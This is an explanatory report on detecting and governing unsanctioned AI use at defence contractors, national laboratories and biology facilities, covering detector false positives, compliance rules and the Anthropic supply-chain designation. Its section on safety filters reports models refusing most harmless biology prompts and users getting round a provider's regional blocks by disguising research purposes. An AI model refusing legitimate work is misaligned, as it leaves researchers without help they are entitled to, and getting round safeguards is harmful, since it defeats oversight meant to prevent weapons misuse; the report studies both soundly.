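Language models can read many kinds of records together, but some flag far too many harmless ones. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two models 385 log entries, four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four, but GPT-4o, now an old model, also flagged nearly half of the harmless entries, so its precision was 2.3%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that labelled every entry harmless would be 99% accurate.

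Flynt tested ten models from late 2024 to early 2026 and found a similar problem. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same on their final verdicts, but in an initial period when nobody had done anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 employees and Llama flagged 39. Even DeepSeek's rate, about 2%, matches the rate that produced 99 false cases at the contractor.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) gives the best figure from real workplaces. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts, and 80.1% were correct. Precision was 81.0% for activity after an intruder had got in, when there was more evidence to combine, and 72.9% for the first sign of entry. The result is weak evidence about unsanctioned AI use because customers chose which alerts to grade and the alerts concerned attacks.

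### An order of inquiry

An alert may well be wrong, so an investigator should start with the checks that intrude least on the employee. Suppose the contractor's systems report that a propulsion engineer's laptop sent data to an unapproved AI service.

1. **Confirm the service.** The investigator checks that the address really belongs to an AI service, that a person and not a background program made the connection, and that the engineer had no exception to the rule. They also check who was using the machine and the account. In Flynt's simulation, an insider tricked a colleague by phone and then signed in to the colleague's account. All ten models noticed the link between the call and the login, but eight of them still treated the colleague as a suspect.
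2. **Confirm the data.** The amount sent, the label on an attached file and the name of the content rule that matched may show whether sensitive material was involved. The investigator can learn all of this without reading the prompt.
3. **Establish intent.** The simplest method is to ask the engineer. They may not have known the rule, may have followed a manager's instruction, or may have given an agent access to a folder without realising that it would send the contents to a model. The investigator should preserve the existing logs before this conversation, but does not need to open them.
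4. **Open the content.** If the earlier steps leave a serious question unanswered, someone with the right clearance reads the relevant conversation and records why this was necessary. They do not need the engineer's other chats.

Many false alarms would end at the first step, before anyone had read a private message or questioned an employee. The order follows from the principle that an employer should check whether a less intrusive method would be enough, which Canale and Soulis take from the French data protection authority. No study appears to have tested this order.

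The order of steps should change when damage may be continuing. If someone is sending a restricted protocol to an outside service, the employer should stop the transfer first. It may also need to read the content the same day to find out what has left the organisation, particularly since the provider may soon delete its copy.

### Choosing a response

Employers can respond in several ways, and the cost of a mistake differs greatly between them.

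| Response | Cost when the alert is wrong | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the connection or upload | Interrupted work | Known services and marked files | Misses unlisted services and private devices |
| Warn before sending | A few seconds | Careless mistakes | The employee can ignore it |
| Notify, and require acknowledgement | An interruption and some loss of trust | People who don't know the rule | Usually comes after the data has gone |
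| Discipline | Possibly a career or a clearance | Deliberate or repeated misuse | Discourages reporting |
| Supply an approved tool | None for the individual | People with a legitimate need | Does not stop deliberate concealment |

Discipline needs far stronger evidence than the other responses do. If the contractor punished everyone with both signals, about five of the 29 people punished would be innocent. A warning can reasonably follow a single weak signal.

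Canale and Soulis chose to have their detector show notices rather than block tools. They argue that most users act in good faith, employers already have other tools for blocking, and blocking without good visibility pushes people towards private devices. The notice lists the unapproved tools found and links to the employer's policy. The employee must tick a box to close it, and it returns at every scan until the tools are removed. The resulting record is useful but does not prove that the employee read the notice, because any program running under the employee's account could create the same entry.

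Canale and Soulis warn that a detector that interrupts ordinary software work would lose its users' trust within a day. They recommend a trial period in which the detector reports to the security team but shows employees nothing. The trial would also let the employer estimate the false positive rate in its own workplace, which a supplier's tests cannot do. The employer should still tell staff about the monitoring before it begins.

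An approved tool removes a common reason for breaking the rule. The UK NCSC's 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, recommends a quick and simple process for requesting tools and ways to move data from unapproved services to supported ones. It also advises a no-blame approach, because punishing one person makes colleagues less willing to admit their own unapproved use. The Australian government's advice in *Manage unapproved AI use* adds that some people hide their use because they think others will consider it lazy or cheating. Managers might ease that worry by openly using the approved tool, but providing a better tool will not.

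Nobody seems to have compared these five responses in a trial, so the case for each rests mainly on reasoning and experience with older technology.

### Whether bans work

In September 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to try to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it. David Chismon of the NCSC told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". The agency recommended setting clear limits on what counts as secure use and building a culture in which staff can discuss the tools they want. According to ITPro, it also urged employers to find out why people use unapproved tools and to offer secure alternatives. This advice is sensible for most employers, but it is based on general security experience, not a measured comparison of policies.

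Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, appear to offer firmer evidence, since their model finds that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline. The model has five levels of governance. At each level it counts how many of seven kinds of technical control are active, such as content inspection and web filtering, and calculates the remaining gap in protection:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of controls active)

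The lowest level, "Prohibition", is a written ban with no technical controls, so the share is zero and the gap stays, by definition, at the baseline of 0.77. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08. This result follows from how the two researchers built the model, as they partly acknowledge by calling it directional, not empirical. It is a fair reminder that a written rule needs enforcement, but it is not evidence about a ban backed by blocked connections and locked phone cabinets.

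In 2026 an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network would not stop a personal device that connects some other way. Tighter access to data could help however the device connects, because it limits which records employees can obtain and upload.

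### When one disclosure is too many

A weapons laboratory could object that the NCSC's advice suits ordinary businesses, which can survive an occasional leak. A laboratory cannot recall a leaked weapons design, so reducing disclosures may not be enough, and waiting for a second signal may take too long.

The objection has some support from a model of honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that nobody needs for normal work. In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared acting on an employee's first, second or third contact with a decoy. For each rule, they chose the number of decoys and the length of monitoring that minimised the combined harm from undetected insiders and false accusations. When they treated a false accusation as at least as harmful as a unit of undetected time, waiting for more evidence did less total harm in every case they tried. When they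 treated a unit of undetected time as ten times as harmful as a false accusation, acting on the first contact did the least harm in six of nine cases.

Acting early flagged many innocent employees. In one typical case, where each rule had to catch 99% of malicious insiders, acting on the first contact flagged 63% of innocent employees. Acting on the second contact flagged 28%, and acting on the third flagged between 6% and 16%.

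Another assumption in the model is that one employee in five is malicious. If only one in 100 were, as at the invented contractor, there would be about 25 times as many innocent people for each offender. An offender's undetected time would then have to do roughly 250 times as much harm as a false accusation to give the same balance. That may well be true for a weapons design but is unlikely for most documents in the same building.

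The laboratory can avoid much of this dilemma by using different standards of evidence for different responses. Holding an upload until someone has checked it is worthwhile on average if

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of a mistaken hold

At 29% precision, holding uploads is justified if stopping a harmful one prevents at least 2.5 times or so as much harm as delaying an innocent one causes. At 4% precision, it has to prevent about 25 times as much. Either condition is easy to meet when the material is a weapons design and the delay is 20 minutes. The laboratory could therefore hold uploads from its restricted systems on a single weak signal and call the employee at once. Suspending a clearance does much more harm to an innocent person, so that decision should wait for the inquiry.

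Strict controls of this kind are compatible with a no-blame approach to honest mistakes. They may even depend on it, because a laboratory that effectively blocks unsanctioned use on its own network will have to rely more on colleagues and the limited amnesty discussed earlier to learn about private devices.

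## Defence contractors and the duty to certify non-use

A US defence contractor that finds restricted material in an outside chatbot must decide how to treat the employee, but it may also have to report the event to the government within days and check whether its own security certificate is still true. In 2026 many contractors also had to search for products made by the AI company Anthropic and certify that they did not use them in defence work. They found it much harder to show that a model was absent than to detect one.

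### The rules on unclassified information

Much of the sensitive material at a defence contractor is controlled unclassified information (CUI). This includes information that a company creates for the government as well as information it receives from the government, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Technical data about a weapon often qualifies, but trade secrets that a company neither received from the government nor created for it do not.

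Contractors' main duties come from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. The clause requires contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to meet 110 security requirements from SP 800-171, published by the standards agency NIST. It also sets terms for using outside cloud services and requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

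In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow these rules. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a three-level programme that checks whether they comply.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
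| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company every three years, or an accredited outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110 and 24 more | The Defense Department, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. CMMC terms began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, and the department is phasing them in over 36 months.

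CMMC tests whether a company has the right protections in place. An assessor who visits every three years is unlikely to learn that an engineer pasted a test result into a chatbot, so a certificate is weak evidence that a company has no unsanctioned model use.

### From paste to report

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes missile parts has written a test report under an Army contract. At 10:00 on a Monday, the engineer pastes a paragraph of it into a personal chatbot account. The company's DLP software logs an alert a minute later. An analyst opens the alert on Wednesday and confirms at 11:00 on Thursday that the text came from the report.

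| Question | Settled text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the paragraph CUI? | It is if the company created it for the government and a law, regulation or policy calls for controls | Whether a loose paraphrase, or one number out of context, still needs those controls |
| Did the paste break the security rules? | Company systems that hold CUI must meet the 110 requirements, and the clause has terms on outside cloud services | Whether a service that only the engineer signed up for counts as one the company uses |
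| Must the company report it? | The clause requires reports of cyber incidents and sets a 72-hour limit | Whether a voluntary paste is a cyber incident, and when the 72 hours begin |
| Is the company's certificate still true? | The company must affirm each year that it meets the requirements | Whether one employee's breach makes that affirmation wrong |

The deadline depends on when the clock starts. If it starts with the confirmation, the company has until Sunday morning. If it starts with the alert, the deadline is 10:01 on Thursday, an hour before the analyst has confirmed anything. A contractor with a long queue of unread alerts could then miss a deadline without knowing it had one.

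If an employee pastes controlled information into an unapproved model, a cautious contractor would treat it as an incident and count the reporting deadline from the alert, since an unnecessary report does little harm compared with a missed one. A single paste probably doesn't make the annual affirmation false, because the requirements concern the company's protections and no protection stops every mistake. Routine pasting that managers know about could make the affirmation false and expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act.

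### What the GAO study found

GAO examined the Defense Department's plans for introducing CMMC. The plans covered six of the seven elements GAO expects in a strategy, such as goals, costs and responsibilities. They only partly covered the seventh, the outside factors that could make the programme fail. The department agreed to assess these factors and plan for them.

The most serious factor may be a shortage of assessors. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, but by December 2025 only 92 organisations, with 633 certified assessors, could carry out the outside assessments for Level 2. Other organisations were awaiting approval. GAO did not estimate the shortfall. If even a tenth of the companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about 72 a year.

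The cost of an assessment may also lead some companies to leave defence work. The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type, and roughly three-quarters of the companies are small businesses.

The rules also lag behind the standard they are based on. NIST issued a new version of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still used the previous version, which dates from 2020, before chatbots were common in offices. Officials told GAO that they could waive assessments if problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would leave the underlying problems unsolved, and that frequent use could defeat the purpose of the programme.

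Training was also at an early stage. The CMMC office hoped that about 113,000 people in the department's purchasing workforce would take an introductory course within a year, but 267 had finished it by September 2025. Programme staff choose the CMMC level for each contract. A programme manager who does not understand CUI may set the level too low, which would give the contractor less reason to watch what its staff send to outside models.

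### The Anthropic designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, the department's deadline, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher advised clients that this ban appeared to go beyond what the statute the department was probably relying on allows, although the department might enforce it informally. The firm also noted that the government had previously used such powers against foreign companies like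 Kaspersky and Huawei (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*).

The formal determination followed on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the prohibition into all contracts with defence companies.

The department argued that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. It also feared that Anthropic might build its own limits into a future version of Claude, which the department could not fully inspect. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for the two excluded uses, and that the company could not access or alter a model once the department had installed it. It also said the government was punishing it for its public criticism.

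The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, which covers national security systems. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process, and did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. It also held that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

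In September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit reached the opposite result on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority's reasoning covered contractors integrating Claude into the department's systems as well as the department doing so itself.

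The judges disagreed over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that it does not, so a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract can qualify as one. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could reach many ordinary licence terms.

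| Statute | Ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Blocked; observers expected the government to appeal |
| FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) | In force; Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the FASCSA case as still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take up the case. As far as the public record shows, contractors entered December 2026 with one designation blocked and the other still binding.

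The August ruling did not settle Anthropic's status, though many contractors could easily have thought it did. Within days, a senior Pentagon official said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The FASCSA designation was separate, and the California court had no power over it.

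### What contractors had to sign

By July the demands had reached companies throughout the defence industry. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's advice to contractors, describes how much they varied. Some agencies asked only whether a company used Anthropic products on a particular contract. Others wanted written proof of removal by a fixed date. One type of form was so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box.

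Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their suppliers, so a small firm might receive several forms in the same week. Some questionnaires asked whether any product contained Anthropic technology, whether any subcontractor used it, and whether the company planned to adopt it. Many ended with a certification that cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could have serious consequences.

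The forms often required more than the contract did. Under the FASCSA clauses, a contractor must monitor for the banned product, make a "reasonable inquiry", report any covered use within three business days of identifying it, and plan how to limit the risk. These duties concern work on the government contract, and the government has acknowledged in court that the designation does not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers. Some forms required a "comprehensive audit" of internal systems and suppliers, and some went to companies whose contracts did not contain the clauses.

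If the engineer in the earlier example had pasted the paragraph into Claude, the missile-parts company might have to make two reports, one within 72 hours for the disclosure of CUI and one within three business days for the use of a banned product. If the company identified Claude on the Thursday, the second report would be due the following Tuesday. Whether using an employee's private account counts as use in performing the contract is open to interpretation, but the engineer was working on the contract at the time.

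### Why absence is hard to prove

The Pentagon could block DeepSeek within days in 2025 because it was an outside website. Claude was harder to block because it was already part of other companies' products and of work that contractors had finished. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compares Hegseth's announcement with the ban on Huawei equipment, which was broader in law because Congress had extended it to contractors' commercial operations. Contractors can find and unplug telecoms equipment, but they may depend on Claude without owning, installing or paying for anything with Anthropic's name on it.

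| Where Claude may be | What could reveal it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own accounts and access keys | Contracts, invoices and account logs | Little, if the records are complete |
| A cloud company's service | Settings and bills of the company's cloud accounts | Accounts that a team opened without telling anyone |
| Another company's software | The supplier's written answer | Whether the supplier knows, and whether it changes models later |
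| A subcontractor's work | The subcontractor's certificate | How well the subcontractor searched |
| Finished work, such as code | Project records and saved agent sessions | Work whose records no longer exist |
| An employee's personal account | Proxy logs, content alerts, colleagues | Use on private devices |

Embedded models are probably the hardest for a contractor to find by technical means. Suppose the missile-parts company uses an outside service to summarise contracts. The company's logs would show the connection to that service, but not whether the service then sends the text to Claude from its own servers. The service could also switch from another model to Claude after the company certifies non-use, which would make an accurate certificate out of date even though the company had changed nothing.

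Cloud platforms can also hide the use of a model. The Defense Department itself obtained Claude through partners' platforms rather than directly from Anthropic. A contractor that searches its purchase records for "Anthropic" would find nothing if the charge appeared on a general cloud bill.

Small error rates also add up along a supply chain. If a contractor has 40 suppliers and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly answering "no", the chance that at least one answer is wrong is

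1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Each of the 40 certificates may be quite reliable, but the contractor's statement about its whole supply chain would probably be false.

The contractor's own search has a similar limit. Let p be the chance, before the search, that someone has used Claude on the contract, and let r be the chance that the search would reveal it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there was use all the same is

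p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If there is a 50% chance that staff used an unsanctioned model, and a search has an 80% chance of detecting such use, then after a search finds nothing there is still about a 17% chance that they used one. If half the likely use is on private phones, which the search cannot cover, the chance of detection falls to 40% and the remaining chance of use rises to about 38%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a report of a search that found nothing needs to describe what the search covered.

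Anthropic lets Enterprise customers list personal accounts opened under a company email address and export logs of company accounts. A contractor that cancels its Claude contract to comply quickly may lose access to both, so it should save the list and the logs before it cancels.

The certification demands give contractors a reason not to look very hard. A company that finds nothing only has to sign the form, whereas one that finds a single use must report it within three business days and may have to write a removal plan. Employees have a similar reason to keep quiet, especially those who used Claude legitimately until the rule changed. Nobody appears to have published how many contractors found Anthropic products or how many certificates later proved wrong, so there is no measured detection rate yet.

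### A reasonable search

Mayer Brown recommends that contractors first identify who sent the request, which contract it concerns and whether that contract contains the relevant clauses. It then suggests sorting any use of Anthropic's products into three groups: direct use in performing the contract, use in business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial use. Only the first clearly falls under the clauses, while the second may need legal advice.

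The firm's advice leaves the technical search to the contractor. For the missile-parts company, a reasonable one might take these steps:

1. Collect contracts, invoices and cloud bills since the designation, and save the logs of any Claude accounts.
2. Search the computers and code used on the Army contract for Anthropic's software, access keys and saved agent sessions.
3. Search network logs for connections to Anthropic and to known intermediaries.
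4. Ask each supplier whether its product or work on this contract uses Anthropic's models, directly or through another company, and ask it to report any change.
5. Ask the staff on the contract what they have used, and promise not to punish honest answers about use before they knew of the ban.

The last step, a questionnaire, is cheap and is the only one that covers private devices. It is also the easiest to ruin, because people will mostly answer "no" if it opens with a threat of prosecution.

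How thoroughly a contractor searches should depend on the contract. If only 30 people in a company of 50,000 work on one defence contract, searching every laptop would be expensive and intrusive, and the clauses do not appear to require it. But checking only the list of approved software hardly counts as a search, because unsanctioned use is by definition missing from that list.

### What a certificate can truthfully say

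A company can seldom know that nobody has used Claude on a contract. It can know where it looked, when, and what it found. The missile-parts company could truthfully write something like this:

> Between 1 and 20 July we searched the accounts, invoices, computers and network logs used for this contract, covering the period since 3 March. We found no use of Anthropic products in performing the contract. Six of our seven subcontractors have told us in writing that they use none on this contract, and the seventh has not replied. We did not examine personal devices.

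This statement is weaker than "we do not use Anthropic products", but the signatory can defend it if an engineer's private use comes to light in October. Mayer Brown similarly advises contractors to state which contracts and clauses they reviewed, what they assumed, and whether they intend to keep using Claude in commercial work. If a contractor finds Claude, Mayer Brown suggests also recording how removal would affect cost and schedule, because the contractor may be able to claim some of that from the government.

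An unqualified certificate gives the government no more information than a qualified one, because it leaves out how the contractor searched. A contracting officer may still dislike a qualified answer, particularly if a competitor has signed without qualification. An agency that wants accurate answers would do better to ask every contractor, on the same form, how it searched and what the search did not cover. If the form has only two boxes, the contractor can attach an explanation and ask the officer to confirm in writing that this is acceptable.

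A certificate is also accurate only as of its date. If a contractor signs in July and learns in September that a supplier has switched to Claude, it has to report the new use and should correct any statement it made about future use.

### Classified networks

A model's absence is much easier to show on a classified network. Employees cannot reach an outside chatbot from it, and a model is available there only if someone has deliberately installed it, so the search mainly involves checking a short list of approved systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished removing Anthropic's models from its own classified systems.

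According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic supplied the Claude model that ran on the department's systems, and cloud companies and the department tested each new version before use. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts or change the installed model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring could not stop a request.

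Unsanctioned use is still possible on such a network. An analyst could put material from one restricted programme into an approved model that colleagues outside the programme also use. Only the organisation's own logs could reveal this, and whoever reads them needs the right clearances.

The remaining risk is a person who carries information out. Banning phones from secure rooms prevents photographs of the screen, but it cannot stop an engineer from typing remembered design parameters into a chatbot at home. The classified network would record only that the engineer had opened the file, as the job required.

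## Biology facilities, national laboratories and AI developers

A defence contractor that finds controlled information in a chatbot can usually cite the contract clause that forbids putting it there. Biology facilities and national laboratories often cannot cite a specific rule, because their rules depend on facts that logs do not record, such as whether a task counts as research. AI developers may have clear rules, but their staff have legitimate reasons to use rival models, and some can also run unreleased models.

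### What the select agent rules require

The strictest US rules for biology facilities concern select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. A facility has to register before it can hold one, and everyone with access needs government approval. The eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lists the duties on information security. A registered facility must:

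- isolate the systems that control security for its laboratories from outside connections, or admit only authorised users
- give each person only the select agent files and applications that their job requires
- protect its entry systems and inventory records from malicious software
- plan its response to breaches of its information systems

Staff must also immediately report suspicious activity, and the loss of any computer containing information that someone could use to get at the agents.

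The rules on security, training and records do not mention AI, so whether they apply to chatbot use depends on what an employee enters. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017) gives examples of the information it covers, including passwords, inventory access logs, security plans and rosters of approved staff. All of these could help an intruder reach a pathogen. The examples do not include a protocol for growing the pathogen, although disclosing one might be more dangerous.

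| What a biologist gives an outside chatbot | Do the select agent rules reach it? |
|---|---|
| A freezer inventory that shows where each agent is | Very probably, since only authorised users may see it |
| The laboratory's security plan | Very probably, for the same reason |
| An unpublished protocol for growing an agent | Unclear: it is "related information" in the ordinary sense, but unlike the guidance's examples |
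| A question from memory about a published method | Probably not |

These answers are interpretations, because the programme does not appear to have published a ruling on chatbots. Its guidance predates chatbots, though its list of risky devices ends with "future technological development". The Federal Select Agent Program's *2019 SA Grams* (2019), a set of notices to registered facilities, explains that guidance does not have the force of law. A facility that wants to forbid the third case should therefore write its own rule.

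Facilities that hold Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous category, must also assess whether staff are suitable before they get access and for as long as they keep it. The rules require self-reporting, reporting by colleagues and a yearly briefing on insider threats. For the continuing checks, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests annual performance evaluations and periodic reviews of criminal records and visa status. Colleagues might notice a virologist using a personal chatbot account, which a criminal record check won't reveal. The easiest improvement is probably to add a few examples of AI use to the yearly briefing, so that staff know which uses to report.

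The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that, outside the select agent programme, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. The policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify such an agent from a computer design, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, is involved. An employer therefore cannot assume that a federal rule forbids risky design work with an outside model.

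Physical work may be easier to detect than design work. Under a second policy, released in November 2026, laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that verify the customer and the sequence. A facility could compare its orders with its approved projects. An order that matches no project would be worth investigating even if nobody knows how the biologist planned the work.

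### Controlled genomic data

Researchers who want individual people's genomic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often have to apply for it and sign an agreement not to pass it on. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) explicitly states that putting such data into a public AI tool, through a prompt or any other interface, breaks that agreement.

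The notice also covers models that researchers train themselves. NIH treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its parameters, as derived from the data. Researchers with NIH's approval may build one, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it when the project closes. NIH was concerned that training data might leak from the model.

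A university's best way to find controlled data in prompts would be to fingerprint the controlled files. Models trained on that data are harder to track, because a model file doesn't show which data went into it and a student may leave with a copy on a laptop. The university would need a list of approved projects and the location of each model, and someone would have to check it when a project closes.

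The rules may change. NIH published a draft of a wider policy on controlled data in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and took comments until 18 March 2026 (NIH, 2026). No final version appears to have followed, so the 2025 notice is still the best guide. It protects the privacy of people who gave samples but does not cover pathogen data as such.

### Open networks, visitors and local models

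A select agent registration covers one physical location, such as a room or a group of buildings. A virologist may work under strict controls in the laboratory and write up the results in an office across campus, on a network the university keeps open for teaching and collaboration. Because that network carries traffic from students' phones and guests' laptops, and much permitted AI use, a connection to a model provider that would stand out in the laboratory is almost no evidence of unsanctioned use in the office.

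Endpoint sensors are also less useful when the employer does not own the endpoints. Suppose an institute has 400 people, of whom 250 use laptops that the university manages. If a sensor has 80% recall on those laptops, and unsanctioned use is equally common in both groups, its recall across the institute is

0.80 × 250 / 400 = 0.50

The real figure could be lower, since people may prefer their own machines for work that they expect the university to question.

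Visiting scientists make it harder to define unsanctioned use. The select agent rules let an approved scientist work at another registered facility for a set period, and the home facility must tell the host immediately if it ends that person's access. These rules govern access to the pathogen but don't cover the visitor's AI accounts. A visitor may use a chatbot that the home university licenses for the project but the host has never assessed. The host should settle whether this use is sanctioned before the visit, because it would need the home university's help to search the visitor's laptop or obtain the account's records.

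Biologists also run specialised models on their own computers. ESMFold and RoseTTAFold, for instance, predict a protein's shape, and ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that should fold into a given shape. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which a general language model directs such tools, 36 in one system and 38 in another. A network log might show the contact with the language model but not the biological work, which happens on the university's own machines.

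These programs look like ordinary scientific software to a security team, and usually they are. The same program could help one group design a vaccine and another alter a toxin, depending on the input. A facility could screen the sequences that people submit to its shared computers, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. At an institute that studies dangerous pathogens, most matches would come from approved projects, so screening would be useful only with an accurate list of who works on what.

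### Whether safety filters push researchers to other models

An approved model may refuse to help biologists, which gives them an unusual reason to leave it. Good evidence shows that safety filters block legitimate biology work, but it is much less certain whether researchers then turn to unapproved models.

Weidener and colleagues measured how often 19 language models refused 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of task but changed the protein. One set asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. In the harmless version, the target is EGFR, a human protein that cancer drugs often attack. The other two versions use a protein from tuberculosis bacteria and a bacterial toxin on the select agent list. The researchers gave each prompt to every model five times, and three other language models judged whether each answer was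 a refusal.

Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts. The model at the top, Kimi K2.6, must have refused a lot of harmless work. Each risk level had the same number of prompts, so even if Kimi refused everything in the two riskier groups, its refusal rate for harmless prompts was at least

3 × 94.9% − 200% ≈ 85%

A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. The researchers instead subtracted the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for the riskiest ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused no more of the risky prompts than earlier versions did and scored 65% lower, most likely because it refused more of the harmless ones.

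The study has limits as evidence about a working laboratory. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had encountered such refusals in their own work. They used a one-line instruction that described the model as a biology research assistant and did not mention the user's institution or approvals. The models date from May 2026 or earlier.

However, Anthropic's own account, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), supports the main finding. Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would stop many legitimate ones. The system passed blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. By August, Anthropic had reduced these switches by about 85%, but it said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research because virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the filter. Anthropic's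 reason for filtering was that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

Neither source tracked what researchers did after a model refused their questions. Some might rephrase the question, accept the weaker model or apply for vetted access. The nearest evidence is Microsoft's poll of ordinary UK employees, some of whom attributed their unsanctioned use to the lack of an approved option. Biologists whose approved model refuses their questions are arguably in the same position, but that is an inference.

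Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse described five cases in which users got round regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, according to KEYT, a US television station. Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were "working scientists" and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. The cases are evidence that some scientists will work around a provider's controls, but not that they will switch to another company's models, since these users kept using Claude and Anthropic has no record of what people do elsewhere.

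If switching does happen, it could make matters worse. Three of the 19 models in the refusal study refused only one of 75 attempts at requests that any well-designed model should turn down. A biologist who switches from a strict model to a permissive one moves outside both the original provider's safety monitoring and the employer's.

A facility whose approved models run through a gateway could measure whether staff switch to unapproved services after a refusal. It would count how often a person connects to an unapproved service within an hour of a refusal, then compare this with that person's other hours at work. The count needs only times and destinations, so nobody has to read the prompts. If unapproved use is more common after refusals, the facility has a good case for applying to a vetted-access programme.

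### Three rules at the national laboratories

*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the main generative AI policy of the US Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories. The department approved it on 29 December 2025, and the latest available version includes an amendment made on 28 January 2026. The original exempted research, except research meant to develop particular AI applications for the department or the country, such as the Genesis Mission. The amendment removed that exception, so the policy now exempts all use of generative AI for basic or applied research.

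The policy also leaves contractors under existing orders. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, so a typical laboratory physicist may fall outside most of the policy, both as a contractor's employee and as a researcher. Not every tool is acceptable, however, because existing orders still govern the data. The policy also restates that federal staff and contractors must respect security markings when they write a prompt.

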